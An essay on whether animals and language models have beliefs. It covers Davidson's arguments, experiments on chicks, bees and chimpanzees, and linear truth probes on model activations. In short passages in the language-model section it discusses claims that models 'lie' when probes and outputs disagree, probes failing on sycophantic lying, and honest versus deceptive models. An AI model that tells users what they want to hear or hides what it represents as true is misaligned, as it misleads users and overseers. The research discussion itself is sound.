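In a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, runs to the oak and paws at the trunk. Malcolm told the story to show that dogs think, and most people would say that this dog thinks the cat is up the oak. This is natural to say because the cat isn't there, so the dog's behaviour seems to depend on where he takes the cat to be.

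David Hume would have agreed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* quotes his view that animals evidently have "thought and reason as well as men". For Hume, a belief was a lively idea or image caused by earlier sensory experience, and a dog could presumably have such an idea of a cat in a tree. Davidson's "Rational Animals" retells Malcolm's story but draws the opposite conclusion. Davidson thought that belief requires much more than a lively image, and that a creature without language could not meet those requirements.

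### The web of beliefs

One of Davidson's arguments is about what gives a belief its content. In outline, it runs:

1. A belief is about an oak only if the believer has many other beliefs about such things, for example that trees grow, need water and can burn. No single one of these is essential, but a creature with none of them could not be thinking of an oak as an oak.
2. People can think of the same thing in different ways. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and someone can believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree in sight.
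3. Speakers show by what they say which general beliefs they have and how they are thinking of the tree. A dog that paws at the trunk shows neither.
4. So nobody has good grounds for saying that the dog believes the cat is up the oak.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, finds a fallacy in arguments like this. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, it doesn't follow that believers need language, because something else might have definite content too. According to Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, followers of Jerry Fodor think that animals can have beliefs because they can have a language of thought, which need not be a language they can speak. Roskies also doubts that all human beliefs have definite content. A two-year-old who says that the milk is in the fridge may not know that milk comes from cows.

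The dog's web of beliefs may be small. He may expect cats to climb, stay up for a while and come down again, without any beliefs about water or fire. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality". An animal on such an island has reasons for what it does in one kind of setting, such as dealing with other members of its group, but can't use them elsewhere. Hurley accepts that an agent's reasons must be coherent and that the agent must be able to make mistakes. But she thinks an animal can meet both conditions without the inferential integration that Stich treated as a mark of belief.

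Davidson's argument is a good reason to be careful about the words that follow "the dog believes that", but the dog may still believe something even if we can't find the right words for it. "Oak" is a human classification, and the dog may be thinking only of the tall thing in front of him. Some thoughts may be beyond him altogether. According to the teaching notes *Donald Davidson*, Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that we can say a dog expects his master to beat him, but not that he expects his master to beat him tomorrow.

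### The concept of belief and the test of surprise

Davidson's main argument doesn't depend on how finely a dog can think. Roskies reconstructs it as follows:

1. Any creature with propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Any creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Any creature with the concept of belief has language.
4. So any creature with propositional attitudes has language.

In step 2, Davidson claimed that to believe something, a creature must grasp that things can differ from how it takes them to be, and so that it could be mistaken. He supported step 3 with an idea he called triangulation. He thought that a creature can get the idea of a world independent of its own point of view only by talking with another speaker about the same object and comparing their responses to it. Roskies replies that two animals could respond to an object together without speaking. She adds that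 a creature has to see the other animal as part of the outside world before it can compare responses with it, so the idea of an outside world can't come from triangulation.

Davidson proposed surprise as a sign that a creature has the concept of belief. Suppose a man thinks he has a coin in his pocket and then finds the pocket empty. On Davidson's account, he is surprised because he notices that what he believes now differs from what he believed before, so he has a belief about a belief. A loud bang can startle a creature that had no beliefs about what would happen, but that is not surprise in Davidson's sense.

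Psychologists can look for surprise in creatures that don't speak. In an experiment Roskies describes, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Other researchers have found similar reactions in monkeys. Roskies concludes that surprise does not require language. If Davidson is right that surprise shows the concept of belief, then infants and monkeys have this concept without language, and step 3 is false.

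A defender of Davidson could deny that the infants are surprised in his sense, because they may detect a mismatch without thinking about what they had expected. A self-service checkout does this when it sounds an alarm because the weight in the bag differs from the weight on file. The defender has a fair point about looking times, but it creates a problem for step 2. If infants can form an expectation, check it against what they see and correct it without thinking about the expectation, it is hard to see why a believer must have the concept of belief.

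According to Roskies, Davidson's argument seems convincing because "the concept of belief" has more and less demanding meanings, and none of them makes both step 2 and step 3 true.

| What having the concept of belief means | Evidence that Roskies cites | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping that things may not be as one takes them to be | Infants and monkeys look longer at unexpected outcomes | Step 3: the concept requires language |
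| Attributing states with content to others | Subordinate primates approach food when a dominant male cannot see it | Step 3: the concept requires language |
| Understanding that others can have false beliefs | Children usually fail the standard test until about four, but say what they think at two | Step 2: belief requires the concept |

Young children are the most awkward case for Davidson. Hardly anyone would deny that a three-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" believes that it is there, even if she can't yet understand that her brother might believe something false. Some psychologists think that even infants show that they understand false belief in tests that don't use words. If they are right, step 2 could still be true, but step 3 would be false.

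Roskies also considers whether a believer must be able to attribute beliefs to others, not just sight or knowledge. She thinks this ability is the least well established in other animals, and she knew of no compelling evidence that they have it. But she finds no argument in Davidson that a believer needs it.

None of this proves that Malcolm's dog has beliefs, since attributing beliefs to him may just be a useful way to predict what he does. Showing that an animal literally has a belief requires evidence that something inside it works the way a belief would.

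### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, worry that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are too hard to falsify. People who use them for dogs may go on to use them for sunflowers that turn towards the light. To prevent this, Heyes and Dickinson defend their 1990 criterion, under which an animal's action calls for such an explanation only if experiments show that it depends on a desire for some result and a belief that the action brings that result about. If a rat presses a lever because it believes that pressing produces food and it wants food, it should press less when pressing stops producing food or when it no longer wants any.

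Their best-known example is an experiment on chicks by the psychologist Wayne Hershberger. A food bowl moved away when a chick walked towards it and came closer when the chick walked away, so the chicks had to walk away from the food to reach it. They kept walking towards it. A chick that runs to its food in a farmyard looks as if it knows that this will get it fed. Hershberger's chicks kept approaching the food when this no longer worked, which suggests that their behaviour did not depend on that knowledge.

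Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks might still have believed that walking towards food is the way to get it. The chicks got the food about 30% of the time, which may have been enough to sustain that belief.

Heyes and Dickinson reply with evidence from pigeons in a similar predicament. A small visual signal had regularly come before food, so a pigeon pecked at it. Then the experimenters withheld the food on any trial in which the bird pecked. The signal no longer predicted food, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again and the pigeon went back to pecking. One bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the bird had believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but instead it made the bird peck again. An association between the signal and food explains the cycle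 much better.

A failure to meet the criterion doesn't prove that an animal lacks the relevant belief. Heyes and Dickinson admit that the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, Anthony Dickinson and Gerard Dawson found that rats working for a sugar solution behaved differently when thirsty instead of hungry only if they had previously had a chance to consume the solution and food pellets while thirsty. The rats apparently had to learn how good the solution was when they were thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that the rats' desires had no effect on their behavior.

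The chicks might also have been unable to resist approaching the food, whatever they had learned, just as the visitor on the Skywalk can't help shrinking back from a drop she knows is harmless. And the criterion concerns only beliefs about what an action brings about, so a chick that fails it might still represent where the bowl is. Heyes and Dickinson answer that we can't tell whether a representation has content for the animal itself, and not just for the scientist studying it, unless it can guide behaviour that is rational given that content.

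### Bees that update and caterpillars that starve

Flores thinks that all believers must be able to respond to evidence, and argues that even very simple animals plausibly can. Bees seem to make mental maps of their surroundings. When a bee finds pollen, it dances to show the others how far away the pollen is and in which direction, and they add this to their maps. Flores doesn't require the bees to reflect on the evidence or even to be aware that they are updating anything.

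She contrasts them with caterpillars that climb trees to find food, an example she takes from Carruthers. When more light enters one of a caterpillar's eyes, the legs on that side move more slowly, so it turns towards the light. If someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, the caterpillars climb down and starve to death. Flores concludes that they don't use light as evidence of which way is up, and that no belief guides the climb.

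A caterpillar responds to some kind of information, since it turns when the light moves. It fails Flores's test because nothing it encounters at the bottom of the tree, where there is no food, changes its behaviour. The lamp is therefore a good example of the method Heyes and Dickinson recommend. They point out that evolution makes innate routines look rational in an animal's normal surroundings, so researchers have to study the animal where the usual connections no longer hold.

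By this standard, the case for the bees is incomplete. Evolution would have prepared them to fly wherever a dance indicates, and Heyes and Dickinson mention the bee's map as a representation whose status we cannot settle from adaptive behaviour alone. A harder test would be a dance that indicated an unlikely place, such as the middle of a lake. If bees ignored the dance because of what they already knew about the lake, it would be much more plausible that they were weighing evidence.

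In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó agree with Flores that many animals respond to reasons unreflectively. They distinguish this from reflective responsiveness, in which a thinker considers the reasons themselves. The chimpanzee experiments test for reflective responsiveness outside our species.

### Five experiments with chimpanzees

Schleihauf and colleagues ran five experiments with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees, Nautilus reports. In each experiment, a chimpanzee got a clue about which of several boxes held food and picked a box. It then got another clue and could change its choice.

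*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes some of this work. In each of two experiments with 15 chimpanzees, the first clue favoured one hiding place and the second favoured the other. In both experiments, the chimpanzees were more likely to change their choice when the weaker clue came first than when the stronger one did. If the order had made no difference, results this extreme would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

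Whether a clue counted as weak depended on the clue it was compared with. According to Luntz (2025), in *Chimps Can Revise Beliefs When Confronted With Conflicting Evidence. Can You?*, the researchers ranked seeing food as stronger evidence than hearing it, and hearing it as stronger evidence than seeing traces of it. A rattle would therefore be weaker evidence than a view of the food but stronger evidence than a trace.

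Press accounts differ on how consistent the chimpanzees were. Scientific American says they "almost always" chose the box that a model of rational choice predicted. Nautilus reports that they made rational choices two or three times as often as other choices, which would be 67% to 75% of the time. With two boxes, this is clearly better than guessing, but it would mean that a quarter to a third of their choices were not rational.

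ScienceAlert describes the next two experiments. In one, the researchers added a third box to test whether a chimpanzee remembers a weaker clue while acting on a stronger one. In the other, they compared new evidence with redundant evidence, because shaking the same box twice makes more noise but adds little evidence. The chimpanzees responded to the quantity of evidence as well as its quality.

The last experiment tested undercutting evidence. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed either a stone, which would explain the rattle, or a leaf, which would not. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch when they saw the stone or the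 picture, and the effect was about the same for sounds and sights.

The conference abstract describes another experiment, with 22 chimpanzees. A chimpanzee chose a location with or without evidence, and then a competitor chose the opposite location, also with or without evidence. The first chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when it couldn't see that evidence. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they themselves had it.

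This result is weaker than the others, because a difference this large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred if evidence had no effect. A simple rule such as "follow whoever has looked" might also explain it. But the result would be hard to explain if chimpanzees could not tell an informed animal from an uninformed one. That is one of the abilities Davidson might have had in mind when he argued that having beliefs requires a concept of belief.

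### What weighing the evidence predicts

Schleihauf and colleagues report that the chimpanzees behaved as a formal model of rational belief revision predicted. In a simple example of such a model, with made-up numbers, food is in box A or box B, and each is equally likely at first, so the odds are 1:1. A weak clue is three times as likely to occur if the food is in the box it favours as if it is in the other, so it multiplies the odds for that box by three. A strong clue is nine times as likely, so it multiplies them by nine.

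If the weak clue comes first and favours A:

- After the weak clue, the odds are 3:1 for A, so A has a probability of 75%.
- After the strong clue for B, they are 3:9, or 1:3, so A has a probability of 25%. A rational chooser switches to B.

If the strong clue comes first and favours B:

- After the strong clue, the odds are 9:1 for B, so B has a probability of 90%.
- After the weak clue for A, they are 9:3, or 3:1, so B has a probability of 75%. A rational chooser stays with B.

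The rational chooser ends up 75% confident in B whichever clue comes first, because the order doesn't affect the total evidence. Two independent weak clues for A would give odds of 9:1, the same as one strong clue, but hearing the same weak clue again would leave the odds at 3:1 because it adds no evidence.

Undercutting, by contrast, removes the support for A without supporting B. Suppose that a rattle from A is certain if the food is in A, and has a probability of one in nine if it is not, because something else might be rattling. The odds after a rattle are then 9:1 for A. If the experimenter shows that A contains a stone that would have rattled anyway, the rattle is equally likely wherever the food is, and the odds go back to 1:1. Even a slight reason to favour B is then enough to justify a switch.

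Simpler rules can produce some of the same choices:

| Rule | Weak clue for A, then strong clue for B | Strong clue for B, then weak clue for A | Rattle from A, then the stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first choice | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Follow the latest clue about the food | Switch | Switch | Stay |
| Follow the strongest clue so far | Switch | Stay | Stay |
| Weigh all the evidence | Switch | Stay | Switch, if anything favours B |

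A chimpanzee that just followed the strongest clue so far would pass the first two experiments. *The evolution of rationality* reports that the study's co-author Jan Engelmann thinks many other animals would pass them too. The case that chimpanzees do anything more sophisticated therefore depends mostly on the later experiments, especially the one with the stone.

### Whether chimpanzees think about their evidence

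Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence within a reflective process". Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that responding to reasons reflectively means being aware of why one believes something, and that chimpanzees give evidence of this when they change their minds because a reason has been defeated. Engelmann told Scientific American that it is very hard to explain what the chimpanzees did without some notion of reflection.

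The control conditions rule out some simple explanations. A chimpanzee that avoided any box containing something inedible would have avoided the leaf as well as the stone. In the visual version, a chimpanzee that was merely attracted to things that look like food should have stayed with the picture of the apple. But if the food was still visible through the clear screen in that version, a chimpanzee could have stayed with its first choice just because it saw the food there, without remembering why it had chosen that box. The rattle version avoids this problem because in both conditions the sound had stopped by the time the chimpanzee chose again.

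But chimpanzees could have understood what the stone meant without thinking about their own reasons. Suppose a driver hears a knocking sound and fears that her engine is failing, then finds a bottle rolling in the boot. She may think, "I no longer have any reason to worry about the engine." But she could just think, "It was the bottle." The second thought is about what made the noise, not about her evidence or her beliefs. Similarly, a chimpanzee that realised the stone had made the noise would have stopped expecting food in that box. The calculation with the stone uses only probabilities about food, stones and rattles.

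The results are therefore good evidence that chimpanzees keep track of what a clue shows and adjust when something else explains it. This response is much richer than a caterpillar's, but the chimpanzees may still not be treating the rattle *as* a reason. A more direct test would give a chimpanzee grounds to doubt itself. For instance, it might learn that it often makes mistakes in dim light, and then have to decide whether to stick with a choice it made at dusk.

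Other experiments come closer to testing whether apes recognise that they could be wrong. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) had chimpanzees choose between two cups, one of which contained food, and then offered them a smaller but certain reward in place of their choice. The chimpanzees were more likely to accept if they had not seen which cup the food went into. In further experiments, they changed their choices appropriately when they learned what was in the cup they had not chosen. Jones and Call suggest that an animal does not need language to reason that the food is in one of two cups, is not in this one and so must be in the other.

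Davidson would have had to deny that these chimpanzees understood they might be wrong, because he thought that such understanding needs language. He could say that they accepted the smaller but certain reward because a weak expectation of food motivated them less. That explanation doesn't require them to have thought about their guesses.

*Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that apes looked for more information when new evidence conflicted with equally strong old evidence. They first checked the place where they had originally thought the food was, so they apparently still had their earlier view in mind. If they had been considering only the latest piece of evidence, as Brian Leahy and Susan Carey had worried animals in such studies might, they should have started with the place the new evidence favoured. However, the apes may have been comparing two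 possible locations of the food rather than two reasons for belief.

In a test that Blakey and colleagues report in *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025), dogs and pigs did less well at learning to distrust a source. One person always indicated the screen where a reward was, while another was right only half the time. Both people then used a new gesture. An animal that had worked out who was unreliable should have been less willing to follow that person, but the dogs and pigs became less willing to follow either of them. They may have concluded that the whole arrangement was unreliable, or just lost confidence in following people.

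Two-year-old children also failed to distinguish between the two people. Adults respond more selectively to unreliable sources, according to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*. The two-year-olds' failure is a reason not to require reflective responsiveness for belief. Many can already say where they think a toy is, and it would be odd to say they don't believe it just because they can't yet work out which adult to distrust.

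Helton's condition, which covers any strong evidence available to the believer, is also hard to apply to these experiments, because nobody has shown that every sort of strong evidence would change the chimpanzees' beliefs about where food was. They did revise their view in response to sights, sounds, traces and perhaps another animal's choice, which is a much wider range of evidence than can change the visual system's assumption about light. Nobody has shown that most human beliefs meet the condition either, so it would be unfair to hold this against the chimpanzees alone.

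### Conscious endorsement without speech

The experiments measured choices, and choices can't establish what a chimpanzee experiences. Like the doctor's unconscious duplicate, an unconscious duplicate of a chimpanzee would presumably behave just as the original did. There are good reasons to think chimpanzees have experiences, such as how similar their brains are to ours, but these reasons don't depend on the experiments. Even if chimpanzees are conscious, they may not consciously judge that the food is in a particular box. They may picture the food there, or feel drawn to the box.

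The evidence for access consciousness is better. A chimpanzee can use information about where the food is to choose a box, and combine it with later clues of several kinds. It can't report the information in words, but a person with temporary paralysis can't either, and may still have access to it. Chimpanzees that accept a smaller reward after a guess also give some sign of how confident they are. A philosopher who requires only that a belief be available for reasoning and action could reasonably accept that these chimpanzees have beliefs.

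Endorsing a belief is different from weighing the evidence for it. A chimpanzee that stays with its box despite a weak clue for the other one is sticking to its view, but no other chimpanzee can ask it why. The animal that faces a competitor does take into account that the competitor has seen something, and this may be as close as the experiments come to an exchange of reasons. Schleihauf suggests to Scientific American that discussion makes human rationality special, because people "give and ask for reasons". Chimpanzees do not take part in this practice, however well they weigh evidence, so they lack the answerability that Hieronymi finds in human belief.

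## Representations inside language models

Researchers have to infer what a chimpanzee believes from what it does, because it can't tell them. A language model can produce the sentence "I believe that Paris is in France", but this is weak evidence that it believes anything, because its training rewards likely continuations of a text and answers that people rate highly. The usual ways of getting honest answers from people don't work on a model either. For example, an economist can find out which of two things a person thinks is more likely by letting her choose between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not want it.

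Researchers can read every number inside a language model, change any of them and run the same sentence again, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee's brain. For this reason, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) recommends looking for beliefs inside the model, in the form of something that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses when generating text.

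### From text to activations

Suppose someone types "New Orleans is in". A typical language model processes these words as follows:

1. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. It turns each token into a list of numbers. At first, the list for "Orleans" carries no information about the "New" before it.
3. It passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then transforms each list.
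4. It uses the final list for the last token to give every possible next token a probability. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

The lists of numbers that the layers produce are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Activations exist only while the model is processing a text, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. A pattern of activations is therefore more like a judgement than a standing belief. If a model has standing beliefs, they presumably depend on its weights.

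Information moves only forwards through the text, so when the model processes "The earth is round", only its list of numbers for the last token can reflect the whole sentence. Researchers who want to know whether a model represents the sentence as true therefore usually look at the last token.

### Reading truth with a probe

A probe, the small classifier trained on activations from true and false sentences, usually learns from one layer at a time and never receives the sentences themselves. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a linear probe, which has this formula:

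*p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the list of activations for a sentence, and *μ* is the average list for the training sentences. The probe's own list, *w*, determines how much each activation counts for or against truth. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, the probability the probe gives to "true".

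As a toy example, suppose each list has only three numbers, with *μ* = (1, 1, 1), and that training has produced *w* = (2, 0, −1).

- "Paris is in France" gives *h* = (2, 1, 0.5). Subtracting the average leaves (1, 0, −0.5). The total is 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5, so *p* is about 0.92.
- "Paris is in Australia" gives *h* = (0.5, 1.5, 2). Subtracting the average leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 1). The total is −1 + 0 − 1 = −2, so *p* is about 0.12.

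Geometrically, each list is a point in space and *w* is an arrow. The further a point lies in the arrow's direction, the more confidently the probe classifies its sentence as true, so researchers call *w* a truth direction.

A probe can sort new sentences correctly by reading information that the model never uses. Suppose the next layer in the toy model uses only the second number. The probe reads only the other two, so it could sort every sentence correctly even though those numbers don't affect what the model writes.

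Probes and outputs sometimes disagree about whether a statement is true, and the probes tend to be more accurate. According to *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), some researchers concluded from this that models "lie". Liu and colleagues looked for other explanations and found, for example, that probes are often better calibrated when the model's output is uncertain, meaning that the probes' probabilities more closely match how often the statements are true. This kind of disagreement can arise without the model hiding anything.

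### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation can meet to varying degrees. They think that the more fully a representation meets these conditions, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

The first condition is *accuracy*. If a model's beliefs help to explain why it performs well, many of them should be true. Researchers can test this with settled facts that the model should have learned in training, but not with disputed claims, such as the claim that humans have free will. However, among settled claims, truth correlates with many other properties, so a probe might instead have learned to detect claims that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners accept.

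*Coherence* requires the values that a probe reads from the model to fit together logically, and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. If the probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. It should also give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same probability, and work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Coherence is not enough for belief, because a representation of what is true in some imaginary world could also be coherent.

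*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the representation to work across different subjects. Researchers can test this by training a probe on sentences about cities, for instance, and trying it on sentences about plants or numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, since a representation that differed from subject to subject would be hard for researchers to find and use. They accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. Failing this test is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no beliefs.

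The last condition, *use*, addresses the tree-ring problem. When working out what to write, the model must tend to use the representation as one uses a belief. In one test, researchers ask a model whether a statement is true, then shift its activations along the truth direction from the true side to the false side. If its answers regularly get worse, this is evidence that it was using the representation. A full test is harder to design because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from accurate representations of what is true, but they would write different things.

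### The trouble with negation

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had judged their probes by accuracy alone. They trained the probes on statements about five subjects, such as animals and inventions, and tested them on a sixth, with fairly impressive results. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reconstructed the method for LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model, and added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

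| Statements tested | What the probes had learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Positive statements on other subjects | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Positive statements on other subjects | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | Positive statements on every subject, including these facts, and negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth only in the training sentences. For example, a probe that detected whether the main words belong together would do well on positive sentences and badly on negated ones. They also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that relies on coherence instead of labels, and it generalised poorly too.

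Poulis and colleagues have since found that the result can depend on the layer. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on the positive sentences but misclassified nearly all the negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same positive sentences worked well on both kinds. This suggests that the earlier layers represent something like whether the city and the country match, and that only later layers represent whether the whole sentence is true.

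The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from late layers. But they used an older model, and their probes were small neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns than linear probes can.

Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions become less reliable when the model has to compute an answer. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" requires it to count, and "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" requires several steps of arithmetic. For such statements, probes could detect truth only in later layers and generalised less well. This may not count against belief, since someone who can't do a sum in her head has no belief about the answer either. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth directions, and could help probes generalise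 on questions of fact.

There is more disagreement about whether models represent truth in the same way across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks mostly point in nearly unrelated directions, and rejects the idea of one universal direction. However, it counts any pair with a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly unrelated, which means any pair more than 60 degrees apart. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions would almost always be much closer to 90 degrees apart, so some of these pairs may have a good deal in common. The probes also used activations from the end of the model's own output. For a model, registering that its own answer is correct may be different from representing someone else's statement as true.

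*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) supports a middle position. It tested probes on statements about definitions, observable facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind of statement generally worked on the others, but they failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds did well, which suggests that a general truth direction exists alongside more specialised ones.

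Other results are mixed. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, 2025) partly confirmed earlier findings in two models, but getting probes to generalise to text written by language models remained difficult. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that the sentences before a statement also affect a probe's reading of it. This could be a sensible use of context or mere instability. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect instability, since mild interference from the context can change a model's answers even about facts on which they had been consistent.

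### A test of all four conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions to language models of the kind described above. They used linear probes on the residual stream, which is the list of numbers that each layer updates for each token, and on individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another.

| Condition | What they examined | Result |
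|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether probes could tell true statements from false ones | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across domains |
| Use | The effect of pushing activations along a probe's direction | Reliable changes in behaviour |

The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, and support the view that language models can have propositional attitudes on those accounts.

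The models fell short mainly on coherence. Human beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfection from models. But if a model's representation of a fact changes too much with the wording, it is hard to say what the model believes about that fact.

The result for use is an advance on decoding because it shows that the truth direction can affect what the model does. It doesn't fully show that the model normally relies on that direction. Pushing activations beyond the range they reach on their own might change the output for some other reason, much as an electric shock can move people's arms without showing how people usually move them. A useful further test is to remove the direction and see whether the model gets worse at tasks that depend on knowing the facts. The result for uniformity depends on training the probe on varied examples, which fits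 the finding that a probe trained on one kind of truth can miss another.

### From representations to beliefs

Some critics argue that language models can't have beliefs because all they do is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, and humans came to track the truth partly because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise track truth because this helps it predict text. The reply removes this objection, but only evidence about the models can show whether they track truth.

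Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think there is strong evidence that they represent the world. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all:

- **Information.** The system's internal states must carry information about the world.
- **Causal power.** Those states must help to produce its behaviour.
- **Reasoning.** The system must reason with them in ways that everyday psychology would recognise.
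- **Structure.** Relations between the states must mirror relations between the things they represent, as with models' representations of colours and directions.
- **Selection.** The states must have come about through a process like evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training is such a process.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a description of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all. Probes could use its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This is hard to explain unless the model had learned something about the board from the moves.

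A belief must guide action as well as represent the world, so Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether what models write is stable enough to be best explained by goals. The way models play certain games suggests that they can plan, but Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

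The case is stronger for language agents, programs that give a language model a memory, goals and a way to act. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent recorded what it observed as sentences in a file. The language model picked out the important sentences, drew general conclusions from them and made a plan for the day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what they would like to do and used their suggestions.

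Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has beliefs on most standard theories. A dispositionalist can say that the agent acts in ways that would make sense if the sentences in its file were true. An interpretationist can say that all those conversations are very hard to explain without mentioning the party. Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to have experiences as part of belief, so on his view an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer, like the doctor's unconscious duplicate.

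Some of these theories make it very easy to have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a simple program could have beliefs if it learns to respond to its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. Someone who finds this implausible may decide that the theories are too permissive.

The argument also places the agent's beliefs outside the model's activations, which are what probes measure. The best candidate for a belief in Smallville is a sentence in a file that the language model rereads when needed. Suppose the file contains the sentence "The party is on Friday", but a probe classifies it as false. If the agent still tells everyone to come on Friday, a dispositionalist would probably say that it believes the party is on Friday. The probe might have detected a belief of the underlying model, or no belief at all.

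### Whether probes need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (draft, May 2026) that internal methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes. One problem is that researchers choose which concepts to look for. In the Othello work, sorting squares by colour gave very different results from sorting them by whose turn it was. Similarly, a probe for truth might instead have found the property of being widely believed by experts, which mostly applies to the same sentences.

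Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. The military commander in Alston's example may apply his assumption that the enemy has taken the hill to many questions and keep it consistent with his other assumptions. A similar state in a model could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard without being a belief. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what changes them, since beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell which one a model has, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and see how the model behaves.

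For example, researchers could ask a model whether a mushroom is edible, first when a mistake would be harmless and then when it would kill someone. If the model's advice becomes more cautious but a probe gives the same reading, the probe may have found something like a belief. If the reading changes with the stakes alone, acceptance is a better explanation. The probe is useful here because the researchers also vary the stakes and observe the model's behaviour.

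Friedman and Duede recommend combining internal methods with demanding tests of behaviour in many contexts. Herrmann and Levinstein already require a representation to affect behaviour, but a single kind of true-or-false question can't show that it affects behaviour the way a belief would. Behaviour alone would not be enough either, because a model playing a character who thinks the earth is flat might answer just as a believer would.

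### What the four conditions leave out

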